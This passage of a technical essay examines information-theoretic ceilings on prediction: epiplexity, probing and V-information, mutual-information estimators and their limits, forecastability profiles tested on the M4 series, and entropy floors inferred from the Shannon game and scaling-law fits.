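The formal definition also doesn't fully answer the paper's own objection to V-information. It limits how long the chosen program can run, but not how long it takes to find that program. Suppose all the messages in a large data set are encrypted with the same 256-bit key. A program that contains the key can decrypt and predict them within the time limit. The key adds only 256 bits to the program's length, and those bits count as structure although the key is random. The time-bounded entropy is then about the same as for the plain text, even if no practical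 learner could find the key.

The practical estimates do include training time, because the "program" is a set of instructions for repeating a training run. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this is close to I(θ;Dₙ), the total extra loss from not knowing θ in advance, from the previous section. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is heuristic. A more rigorous one adds up the KL divergences between a teacher model and a student that trains on the teacher's output. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, though the two mostly rank data sets similarly.

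*Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and could guide training directly. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes choosing training data with faster estimates that use the current training loss instead of the final loss.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, but not whether that structure is useful for a given task. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on new tasks.

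### What a probe measures

Researchers often train a small predictor, called a probe, to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's activations. They disagree about what a successful probe shows.

On one view, the probe estimates the mutual information between the activations and the property, so the best probe is the most powerful one. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* notes that better predictors bring V-information closer to mutual information. But this makes the answer predictable, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that even an untrained transformer's final state almost surely keeps all the prompt's information about any property.

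The other view is that the probe measures V-information, where V is the family of probes. A successful linear probe then shows that the property is in a form a linear predictor can read, which is not true of most random networks or of raw text. With a more powerful probe, it is unclear how much of the computation the network did. In the XOR example, a small neural network used as the probe can extract 0.531 bits from the two raw bits, although nothing before the probe has computed their XOR.

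This second view seems more useful, because the choice of V becomes part of the question. It also allows comparisons with a baseline B, such as the model's first layer. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a representation Z adds to the baseline:

H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z).

If B is the first bit in the XOR example and Z is the second, Z adds 0 bits for a linear probe and 0.531 bits for a small neural network.

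A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Xu and colleagues tested methods that train a representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a neural network that tries to predict it. On three data sets, the methods worked against the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could still extract the attribute.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe found. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information about a binary target. One system always classifies the target correctly, and the other is wrong half the time. V-information measures how well the best predictor in V can do with a system's representation, but the system itself may use that representation differently.

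### Step-by-step reasoning

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. By the data processing inequality, those steps cannot add information. If a model computes its reasoning R from the question X, perhaps with random numbers, then

I(X,R;Y) = I(X;Y),

and the ceiling is the same with or without the reasoning. It may seem to follow that reasoning cannot help.

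This conclusion is correct only for a learner already at the ceiling. In the binary example, a learner that puts 90% on the reported value cannot improve by thinking longer, because the remaining uncertainty is due to noise in the report. But most learners are below the ceiling, and reasoning can bring them closer. In the XOR example, one step of reasoning, writing down the exclusive or, raises logistic regression's gain from zero to the maximum of 0.531 bits.

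Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 54. They trained some transformers to predict the row after 64 steps directly, and others to predict every fourth row in turn, ending with the same row. With little computation, the direct models gave the shorter total description of the data. With enough computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule itself. Models that predicted only 2, 4 or 8 rows did no better than the direct ones, perhaps because their steps were only slightly easier, which didn't make up for having to predict extra rows.

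The experiment was easier than ordinary reasoning in one respect, because the models trained on correct intermediate rows, whereas a language model often has to find useful steps by itself. If one-way functions exist, there are also problems that no feasible amount of reasoning can solve. A chain of reasoning of polynomial length is a polynomial-time computation, so it cannot predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

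### Synthetic data

The argument against synthetic data is similar. Suppose a model trains on real data D and then generates synthetic data S. Everything S says about the unknown source θ comes from D, so

I(θ;D,S) = I(θ;D).

An ideal Bayesian learner that has D gains nothing from S. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that learns from experience. Any information the agent's updated state gains about its environment must come through the data the agent observed.

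On the other side, Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level using only games against itself. The rules of chess already determine the best moves, so in Shannon's sense the games added no information about them. But no computer can work out perfect play directly from the rules, and the network could learn useful patterns from the games.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar argument about simulated market crises. A risk model can learn from the simulated prices because they contain regularities it hasn't yet learned. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply. The value of synthetic data therefore depends on what information the learner already has and what it can compute.

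Even rearranging data can help a model learn more from it. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Both orders contain the same information, but putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised the estimated epiplexity. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, models trained on the two orders solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained with the position first was better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that a model learns more about the board when the predictions are harder, though one comparison can't show that epiplexity caused the improvement.

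Finzi and colleagues advise generating synthetic data with functions that have no simple, fast inverse, because an easily reversible function cannot add much to the time-bounded total. But lacking such an inverse is not enough. The output of Rule 30 was hard for the transformers to predict, yet they learned almost nothing from it.

In practice, synthetic data often bring in new information because people or instruments check them. If a chemist tests a model's proposed molecules and keeps only those that work, the selection depends on the outcomes, W, of real experiments. These outcomes can raise the ceiling by I(W;Y|X), as leaked answers did, but here the learner may legitimately use them.

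## Can the ceiling be measured, and can it show whether the data or the model is at fault?

A model's log loss on new data bounds the ceiling, but only from one side. No model has an expected log loss below H(Y|X), so

I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − expected log loss.

A good model therefore puts a lower bound on the information the input has about the target. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) uses the standard result that if the log loss always lies between 0 and F, its average over N independent cases is within F × √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the binary example, where the report is right 90% of the time, a learner that puts 80% on the reported value has a log loss of 0.32 or 2.32 bits. On 10,000 new cases its average loss is about 0.522 bits, with a 95% margin of 0.032. The target has 1 bit of entropy,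 so the report has at least 1 − 0.522 − 0.032 = 0.446 bits of information about it, compared with a true figure of 0.531.

We can't tell from a model's high loss alone whether the data or the model is at fault. If the loss is 1 bit, the report may be useless, or the model may be failing to use a good report. To conclude that the data is at fault, we need an upper bound on the mutual information, which requires a lower bound on H(Y|X) that holds for every possible model, including those nobody has built. McAllester and Stratos compare such a bound to a proof that superintelligence does not exist.

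Samples alone cannot provide this bound if inputs never repeat. Suppose each input is a random string of 100 bits and each label is a fresh coin flip, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose someone flipped a coin in advance for every possible string, and each label is the recorded result for its string. The input then determines the label, and the mutual information is 1 bit. But as long as no string occurs twice, samples from the two sources look alike. A method whose upper bound is valid 95% of the time for every source must therefore give a bound of about 1 bit at least 95% of the time, even when the mutual information is zero.

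So a useful upper limit needs either assumptions about the distribution, which estimators of mutual information rely on, or several observations of the target at the same input.

### Counting neighbours

The most widely used estimator for low-dimensional data, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004, assumes that the density changes little between neighbouring points. For each of N data points, it finds the k nearest other points in X and Y jointly, and notes the distance to the farthest of them. It then counts how many points are within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The region around the point contains about k/N of the joint probability. If X and Y were independent, it would contain about (n_x/N) × (n_y/N). The estimate is, apart from a small correction, the average over all points of

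log( kN / (n_x n_y) ).

With 10,000 points and k = 5, counts of 500 and 100 give a ratio of 1, the value expected under independence. Counts of 50 and 100 give a ratio of 10, or 2.30 nats. Both counts include roughly the k neighbours themselves, so the estimate cannot exceed about ln(N/k), which is 7.6 nats here.

The assumption fails when the data have many dimensions, because even the nearest neighbours are far away. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, tested the method on Gaussian data in which one pair of coordinates shared 1 bit and all the others were irrelevant. With 13 or more coordinates per variable, 10,000 samples were not enough to bring the error below 0.1 bits.

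### Training a network to recognise true pairs

Contrastive estimators train a neural network to match each input in a batch of n pairs with its own target among the n targets. Random guessing has a log loss of log n, and the estimate of mutual information is log n minus the network's loss. Since the loss cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed log n, however large the true mutual information is. For a batch of 128 pairs, the cap is 4.85 nats. Doubling the batch raises the cap by only 0.69 nats but quadruples the number of comparisons.

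Other variational estimators avoid this cap but have a large variance. They train a network T to approximate the logarithm of p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). MINE, for example, uses the lower bound

I(X;Y) ≥ E[T(X,Y)] − log E′[exp T(X,Y)],

where E averages over true pairs and E′ over pairs shuffled at random. The trouble is the second average. Suppose Y has a million equally likely values and X is an exact copy. The mutual information is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. The ratio is a million for a matching pair and zero for any other, so its average over shuffled pairs is 1. But only one shuffled pair in a million matches. In a batch of a thousand, the average is almost always 0, which makes the estimate infinite, and about once in a thousand batches it is 1,000.

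Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this happens in general. Even if the network has learned the ratio perfectly, the variance of its average over n shuffled pairs is at least

(exp(I(X;Y)) − 1)/n.

When the mutual information is 10 nats, an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 requires at least 2.2 million shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon propose clipping extreme ratios, which reduces the variance but adds bias.

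They also checked whether estimates obey the basic rules of mutual information. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, processing the data should not raise it, and it should double for two independent copies of a problem. On images, no estimator they tested passed every check. Those trained to recognise true pairs did badly when mutual information was high, and those built from generative models did badly when it was low.

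### A limit for every guaranteed lower bound

McAllester and Stratos showed that no cleverer design can remove the problem entirely. Take any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is valid with 99% probability for every distribution. If N is at least 50, then whatever the true distribution, the method's answer is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. A million samples can therefore guarantee no more than about 33 nats.

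The proof relies on repeats being rare. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either, so any lower bound on the information is also a lower bound on the entropy. If a source has a vast number of rare values, we can replace them with a pool of 100N² equally likely ones. In N draws, the probability of a repeat from the pool is at most about 0.5%, so the sample looks the same as before. But the entropy of the new source is at most about the logarithm of the pool's size, plus a small constant. A method that is valid for both sources therefore cannot give a lower bound above that.

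This does not contradict the bound from a model's loss, because that bound requires H(Y). H(Y) is known for a fair binary target and easy to estimate for a short list of labels, but for sentences or images it is as hard to bound from below as the mutual information itself.

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee. They train one model to predict the target without the input and another to predict it with the input, and subtract the second loss from the first. Chen and colleagues used the same subtraction to measure the information between two parts of a text. Both losses are too high, so

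estimate = I(X;Y) + KL gap without the input − KL gap with the input,

which can err in either direction. This is also the formula for usable information, so the method in effect measures what two particular families of models can extract.

The table gives their results for pairs of Gaussian vectors with 128 coordinates, in nats. Each training step used 128 new samples.

| True mutual information | Contrastive estimate | MINE | Difference of entropies |
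|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

The difference of entropies is by far the best estimator here, and it stayed accurate when the models used a logistic distribution instead of a Gaussian. On real text, McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits.

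The method is less reliable if its models fit the data badly. In *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025), it had a large bias when the Gaussian variables were cubed, although cubing leaves mutual information unchanged. The Gaussian test also used a lot of data, with 384,000 samples over 3,000 training steps. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing estimators with new data at every step, because this avoids overfitting and makes them look better than they would be on a real data set of fixed size.

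### Compressing first

High-dimensional data often have a simple underlying structure. Gowri and colleagues take advantage of this by training two networks to compress X and Y to eight numbers each, and other networks to reconstruct both variables from those numbers. They train on half the data, then apply the nearest-neighbour method to the compressed versions of the other half. By the data processing inequality, compression can't increase the mutual information between X and Y, but the estimate can still be too high.

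With 2,000 samples of Gaussian data, the method gave stable estimates for up to 5,000 coordinates per variable, provided only a few of them were related. Its accuracy fell as the number of related coordinates rose from one to nine. When all the coordinates were related, it had no advantage over other methods.

They also built tests from real data by linking pairs of images through their labels. Suppose each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the joint distribution of the labels is known. If each image reveals its label, the images have the same mutual information as the labels. With 5,000 pairs of digits and about 4,400 pairs of protein representations, the compressed method's estimates stayed close to the true values, which were between 0 and 1 bit. The nearest-neighbour method on its own ranked the cases well but underestimated the values, by different amounts for the two kinds of data.

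*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) reports similar tests on Gaussian data, images and text, with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information. The batches had 64 pairs, so an ordinary contrastive estimate could not exceed 6 bits. A corrected version followed the true values more closely than the other estimators across all three kinds of data.

In the broadest comparison, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found that no type of estimator was best everywhere. Nearest-neighbour methods beat variational ones in low dimensions and took much less computation. Estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, performed best with high dimensions and large amounts of information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate mutual information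 when data was scarce.

The estimates depended on how the variables were distributed. For Gaussian data with 64 coordinates and 128 nats of true mutual information, one diffusion estimator estimated about 100 nats. Transforming each coordinate to a uniform distribution preserves mutual information, but it lowered the estimate to about 50 nats.

Compression also helped variational estimators when pairs of colour photographs shared only their class. The estimators failed completely on the raw photographs, but when a separate network first reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, their errors were at most 0.03 nats for true values up to 2.3. This was a favourable case because such networks are good at preserving class. If the shared information were a faint detail, the compression might discard it.

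Even a perfectly chosen method becomes numerically unreliable when dependence is strong. For two Gaussian variables, a small error Δ in the correlation changes the estimated information I by about exp(2I) × Δ. Foresti and colleagues calculate that an error of one part in a million, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, makes values above about 6.6 nats unreliable.

None of these estimates is guaranteed to be a ceiling. If a model's gain is clearly above the estimate, the estimate is too low. If the gain is below it, the model may have room to improve, or the estimate may be too high.

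### Asking the same question twice

Several observations of the target at the same input reveal the remaining uncertainty directly, without a model. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two independent draws of the target for the same input. Their difference has twice the conditional variance of Y, so

½ E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²] = E[Var(Y|X)],

which is the minimum mean squared error. In the Gaussian example, where the target has variance 1 and the MMSE is 0.25, pairs of draws would have a mean squared difference of 0.5. With 1,000 pairs, the estimate of the MMSE has a standard error of 0.011. This is enough to show that R² cannot go much above 0.75, even if nobody has trained a predictor.

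For log loss, repeated labels give a lower bound on H(Y|X), which a model cannot provide. Suppose annotators sort photographs into two equally common classes, and for every photograph 90% of them would choose one class and 10% the other. The learner must predict the label that a randomly chosen annotator would give. As in the binary example, H(Y) is then 1 bit and H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits.

Two annotators disagree about a photograph with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The entropy of a coin with probabilities p and 1 − p is at least 4p(1 − p) bits, which is twice the chance that two tosses differ. So

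H(Y|X) ≥ 2 × disagreement rate = 0.36 bits,

and no model can gain more than 0.64 bits over the marginal predictor. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error of this bound is only 0.008 bits.

More labels per photograph tighten the bound. A simple estimate takes the entropy of each photograph's labels and averages it over photographs. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is too low on average, because a few labels often agree by chance. In this example, its expected value is 0.18 bits with two labels per photograph, 0.385 with ten and 0.454 with fifty. It is still useful because it tends to make the ceiling too high rather than too low.

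The floor, H(Y|X), lies between the entropy estimated from the annotators' disagreement and the model's loss. If a model has a log loss of 0.522 bits and fifty labels per photograph give an estimate of 0.454 bits, better models can reduce the loss by at most about 0.068 bits. The true KL gap is 0.053 bits. If the model's loss were 0.9 bits instead, the floor could be anywhere from 0.454 to 0.9 bits, because the labels give only a lower bound. But with fifty labels per photograph, the bias in the estimate is small enough to calculate, and most of the gap would clearly be the model's fault.

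The repeated draws must be fresh outcomes for the same input, which are often impossible to get. Tomorrow's temperature, for example, occurs only once, and two thermometers would record the same weather, so their readings would differ only through instrument error. If that error had a variance of 0.04 in the Gaussian example, the R² ceiling estimated from paired readings would be 0.96, when the true ceiling is 0.75. If the draws share information W beyond the input X, the estimated floor drops from H(Y|X) to H(Y|X,W). The estimated ceiling is then still a valid upper bound, but too high.

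A more serious mistake is to apply one target's floor to another target. Disagreement among annotators limits how well a model can predict their labels, but not how well it can predict what is in the photograph, because the annotators may overlook something the pixels show.

### More inputs or a better model

Suppose we can either collect a new input X′ or improve the model. By the chain rule,

I(X,X′;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(X′;Y|X).

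The new input raises the ceiling by I(X′;Y|X), while a better model only reduces the KL gap below the existing ceiling.

In the binary example, let X′ be a second report that is also right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the first report's. The two reports agree in 82% of cases, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty about the target, and disagree in 18%, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.258 bits, so the second report adds 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits. By comparison, perfecting the model would gain only 0.053 bits for the learner that puts 80% on the reported value. If the second report were a copy of the first, it would add nothing, although on its own it would still have 0.531 bits of information about the target.

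One experiment is to train the same kind of model with and without X′ and compare the losses on new data. But X′ can lower the loss of a restricted model even if it adds no information, as happened when logistic regression received the exclusive or of its two input bits. In that case the fault was in the model, and the new input corrected it.

With limited training data, a higher ceiling can lead to worse predictions. After n examples, each additional smooth parameter raises the log loss by about 1/(2n) nats per case. With 1,000 examples, a hundred new inputs with one weight each raise it by about 0.05 nats, so including them helps only if together they add more information than that.

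Discarding information can also help. Swaroop, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning for Sample-Efficient CATE Estimation by Leveraging Multiple Outcomes*, estimate how much a treatment helps different patients when the experiment is small but older medical records are plentiful. They use the records to learn a compressed description of each patient, then estimate the treatment's effects from it. The mean squared error is the squared bias from compression plus the variance from the small experiment, so compression helps whenever it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. In the theory they use, for effects with a smoothness of 2, reducing 20 measurements to 4 makes the error shrink with the number of patients N as N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/12). Halving the error then takes 16 times as many patients instead of 4,096 times as many.

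### Forecastability profiles

Time series are a natural place to test whether the data is at fault, because a forecaster usually has only the past of the series and wants to know how far ahead it is useful. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (2007) describes a maximum horizon beyond which forecasts of a stationary economic variable are no more informative than its long-run mean. Catt replaces this single horizon with a forecastability profile, which is the mutual information between the available past and the value h steps ahead, at each h.

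The simplest case is a Gaussian series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus independent noise. The correlation between values h steps apart is φ^h, so the profile is

F(h) = −½ ln(1 − φ^(2h)) nats.

If φ is 0.3, F is 0.047 nats one step ahead and 0.004 two steps ahead. If φ is 0.95, it is 1.16 nats one step ahead, 0.54 at four steps, 0.22 at ten and 0.02 at thirty. (Catt writes that it exceeds 0.5 nats through ten steps and 0.1 nats past thirty, which does not agree with the formula.)

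The profile of a seasonal series can fall and then rise again. In Catt's simulated monthly series, the profile for the current value drops almost to zero at six months, then peaks at 0.49 nats at twelve months, 0.25 at 24 and 0.13 at 36. A rule that stopped at the first uninformative horizon would miss all three peaks.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) therefore recommends listing every horizon where F exceeds a threshold and modelling only those. The threshold depends on what an improvement is worth. For one of Kelly's gamblers, even an improvement of 0.005 nats per bet would multiply his capital by about 148 over 1,000 bets.

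The list also depends on the input. If the input is the latest 13 months instead of only the current one, it carries 0.51 nats of information about the simulated series six months ahead, and about the same amount at every horizon from four to twelve months. The apparent gap in the middle of the year comes from using a single month as input.

This matters because nearest-neighbour estimates become unreliable with long histories. Catt advises using at most three past values and at least 200 observations. In the simulated series, the latest three months would still give only about 0.002 nats of information about the value six months ahead. A result in Morawski (2025) helps in thinking about how much history is enough. As the stretch of future lengthens, the information gained by extending the past from k to k + 1 values approaches the loss from predicting the next value with only k past values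 instead of the whole past.

### A test on 42,355 series

In *An Information-Theoretic Diagnostic Analytics Framework*, Catt (2026) tested whether estimated information predicts forecast errors. The data came from the M4 forecasting competition, which has 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. Of these, 42,355 were long and variable enough for the test.

For each series and horizon, Catt applied the nearest-neighbour method to the early part of the series to estimate the mutual information between one value and the value h steps later. Catt then forecast the later part from ten successive starting points using three methods: repeating the value from the last season; exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight; and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on thousands of series at once. For each horizon, Catt calculated the rank correlation across series between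 the percentage errors and the estimated information. The table gives the averages over horizons.

| Sampling frequency | Series | Repeating last season | Exponential smoothing | N-BEATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 393 | −0.51 | −0.41 | −0.55 |
| Daily | 3,245 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Weekly | 275 | −0.29 | −0.72 | −0.70 |
| Monthly | 29,240 | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| Quarterly | 8,219 | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
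| Yearly | 983 | −0.22 | −0.50 | −0.51 |

For five of the six frequencies, Catt reports correlations of −0.41 to −0.72 between the estimate and the errors of exponential smoothing. The estimate hardly helps for daily series, which Catt attributes to nearly all of them having low errors, so that there is little difference to detect. The correlation with the errors of N-BEATS was also close to zero among the shortest hourly series.

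These correlations are good evidence that a quick calculation on old data can help sort series into easier and harder ones. They do not show how close any forecast came to the ceiling, because rank correlations use only the order of the estimates, not their size in nats, and Catt uses the estimates only for ranking. The ceiling also limits the gain over the marginal predictor, whereas percentage errors depend on the level of a series. A series that always stays between 990 and 1,010 has small percentage errors even if its past does not help predict its future. Adding 1,000 to every value of a series would shrink its percentage errors without changing its mutual information.

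The selection also limits the result. Only 983 of the 23,000 yearly series qualified, mostly because the method needs long histories, and many business series are short.

### Is complexity futile when information is low?

Catt uses the term "complexity futility" for the practical conclusion that when forecastability is low, a more complex model can bring only a small gain, so improvement has to come from better inputs. This follows directly from the ceiling if the gain is measured in expected log loss against the marginal predictor, for forecasts from a given input. Whether it is good advice depends on how well the estimate of forecastability, the baseline and the stability of the series match the theorem.

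In Catt's own data, a more complex method sometimes helped even when the estimated information was low. Among the third of weekly cases with the lowest estimates, the median error was 11.14% when repeating last season, 8.15% with exponential smoothing and 6.65% with N-BEATS. N-BEATS, the most complex of the three, therefore had a 40% lower error than repeating last season in the cases where complexity should have helped least. For yearly series, all three methods had median errors of about 13% in the lowest third.

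The weekly result doesn't refute the theorem. The lowest third of a group may still have plenty of information, and the estimate covers only one past value, while the models use many. Repeating an old value also differs from the marginal predictor, which always predicts the mean. On pure noise, repeating an old value has twice the squared error of predicting the mean, so a better method could halve the error even though the past carries no information about the future. The result does count against the advice to use a simple baseline whenever the estimate is low.

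Complexity also affects estimation error. Suppose the past has 0.005 nats of information about the next value, and a model with ten extra parameters learns from 200 observations. Its estimation gap is about 10/400 = 0.025 nats, so it would do worse than the marginal predictor by about 0.02 nats. Catt rightly warns of overfitting in such cases. But a complex model that learns from thousands of similar series can have a much smaller estimation gap than a simple one fitted to each series alone. N-BEATS, for example, was trained on up to 5,000 series for most data frequencies. The other series help the model learn the true distribution of each series, but they don't change how much information the past of that series has about its next value.

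Changing conditions weaken the claim further, because an estimate from old data describes the old relationship. Suppose the report in the binary example was useless for years and then became 90% reliable. The old data would put the ceiling at zero, although the report now has 0.531 bits of information about the target. Now suppose instead that a reliable report breaks down and is right only half the time. A learner that still assigns 90% probability to the reported value then has an expected log loss of 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 bits worse than ignoring the report. A more complex model that detects such changes could avoid most of this loss, but you could not tell that from the old estimate. Catt accepts that profiles apply only locally when conditions shift, and that estimating a new one may take a lot of data from after the change.

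A low estimate of mutual information is therefore a reason to look for better inputs first, but it doesn't prove that the model is already good enough. The evidence that the data is at fault is much stronger if longer histories also add nothing, if several very different models all fail to beat the marginal predictor on recent data, and if repeated outcomes at a fixed input, where they exist, vary almost as much as outcomes do overall.

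## How close do models of text and images come to the ceiling?

For very small images, models came within a few nats of the estimated floor on log loss in 2020. For text, nobody knows how close they are, because there is no reliable value for the floor, which is the conditional entropy H(Y|X) of the next letter or token Y given the text so far, X. A model's log loss on new text is easy to measure, but it gives only an upper bound on H(Y|X). Long passages hardly ever repeat, so the entropy can't be estimated by counting what follows them, and researchers have relied on human guesses, fitted curves and assumptions about language.

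### Guessing and betting on the next letter

The first careful estimates used people as predictors. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a subject to keep guessing the next letter of an unfamiliar text until they got it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times.

Let R be the number of guesses a letter takes. If the subject always guesses in the same order in the same context, then R and the letter determine each other once the context is known. So

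H(Y|X) = H(R|X) ≤ H(R),

and the entropy of the guess numbers is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. Shannon also derived a lower bound, but it holds only for someone who guesses letters in order of their true probability. With 100 letters of context, the two bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Letter frequencies alone leave 4.03 bits, so the preceding 100 letters have roughly 2.7 to 3.4 bits of information about the next one.

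Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* estimates where in this range the true value might lie by playing the game with simple language models of known entropy. For one model with five letters of context, the game gave bounds of 1.30 and 2.32 bits, while the true value was 1.97. Applying such results to Shannon's range suggests that the entropy of English is at most 1.1 bits per character.

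In 1978 Cover and King asked people to bet on the next letter. This gives a tighter bound on the entropy than asking them to guess, because bets show the probability people assign to each letter, not just how they rank the letters. The method reverses Kelly's gambling argument by calculating log loss from the growth of capital. With 27 symbols and a payout of 27 to 1, a gambler's capital grows by log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits per letter minus the gambler's log loss. If the capital grows by 3.5 bits per letter, the log loss is 1.25 bits per letter, and the entropy can't be higher than that.

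Shannon thought the entropy was levelling off at around 100 letters of context. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2018) describes how Hilberg replotted the same data on logarithmic axes in 1990 and saw roughly a straight line. Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of a block of n letters grows only as √n. The uncertainty about each further letter would then fall as 1/√n, from 1 bit after 100 letters to 0.1 bits after 10,000, and eventually to zero, so a reader with an endless memory could predict every letter exactly. Dębowski finds this unrealistic, though he admits it may be true. He prefers the weaker conjecture that the mutual information between neighbouring blocks grows as a power of their length, which is compatible with a floor above zero.

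### Reading the floor off a scaling curve

Neural networks made another method possible. Their log loss falls smoothly as they get more parameters, data or computation, so one can extrapolate the curve to the value it seems to approach. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the formula

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α,

where x is the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. Since expected log loss is entropy plus KL divergence, they interpreted the constant L∞, called the irreducible loss, as the entropy of the data and the falling term as the KL gap. This assumes that a transformer with unlimited size, data and computation would match the true distribution exactly.

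They shrank web photographs to tiny grids of pixels and trained transformers to predict them one colour value at a time. Each pixel has three tokens, for red, green and blue, with 256 possible values each, so a uniform forecast would have a loss of 5.55 nats per token. The table gives the fitted floors. Its fifth column is calculated from their curves for model size.

| Image size | Tokens per image | Fitted floor (nats per token) | Fitted floor (nats per image) | KL gap with a billion parameters (nats per image) | Computation for a gap of 1 nat per image (petaflop-days) |
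|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 192 | 3.12 | 602 | 4 | 1.9 × 10^3 |
| 16×16 | 768 | 2.64 | 2,026 | 28 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 2.20 | 6,806 | 356 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

(A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day. The floors per token come from the curves for model size and those per image from the curves for computation, so they differ slightly.)

For images of 8×8 pixels, a billion-parameter model came within 4 nats of a floor of about 600 nats, and Henighan and colleagues called such models nearly perfect. For 32×32 images, the gap was about 90 times as large. Closing it appears to require an impractical amount of computation, but that estimate is extrapolated from one type of network from 2020, and a better method could need far less.

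Even the result for the smallest images depends on the fit. When Henighan and colleagues extrapolated from the size of the training set instead of from computation, they obtained floors of 599 nats for 8×8 images and 2,013 for 16×16 images. In the same comparison, extrapolating from computation gave about 2,023 nats for the 16×16 images. The two estimates for the 8×8 images differ by 3 nats, almost as much as the gap itself.

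For language they found no usable floor. Their fit for a model with N parameters was a pure power law, (N/(1.47 × 10^14))^−0.070, with no constant. A short calculation shows why such data can't settle the question. Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, this curve falls from 2.70 to 1.96 nats per token. The curve

0.5 + 2.20 × (N/10^8)^−0.0896

has a floor of half a nat, yet it stays within 0.01 nats of the first curve over the whole range.

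### What the last few nats contain

Increasing the size of an image model can improve its classification even when its loss on predicting pixels is already close to the floor. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their 32×32 image models to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Above about 10 million parameters, the loss on predicting pixels flattened as it approached the fitted floor, but the classification error kept falling along a power law, with no sign of a floor in the range they tested.

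This is less surprising given that the class of a photograph has at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of entropy, about 0.1% of the 6,806 nats in a whole 32×32 image. A model could therefore miss everything that identifies the class with little increase in its loss per pixel. Henighan and colleagues suggest that much of the meaning is in the last few bits. They also mention another explanation, that training on pixels keeps large models from overfitting the labels, as models of the same design did when trained on the labels alone.

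They also measured how much information captions and images have about each other, by subtracting a model's loss with the caption or image from its loss with a blank in its place. The first estimates were about twice as high as later ones because the models had not been trained on blanks, so the researchers fine-tuned them on examples with and without blanks. Billion-parameter models then extracted about 8 nats. The best captioning model had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so a 32×32 image provided only two or three words' worth of information about its caption.

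This is an estimate of usable information, so it can depend on the direction of prediction. Models that produced images from captions gave much higher estimates than models that produced captions from images. The estimates also kept growing with the logarithm of model size, so they describe what particular models could extract and don't set a ceiling.

### Why a fitted constant need not be the entropy

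The best-known floor on loss for text comes from the experiments behind Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022. They fitted a formula for loss that adds a constant to two terms, one that falls as the model grows and one that falls as the amount of data grows. The constant, which is the estimated floor, came to 1.6934 nats per token.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula to them, which gave a constant of 1.8172 with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them, which made improvements look too small to justify continuing. Rounding in the published exponents caused further errors in the predicted losses.

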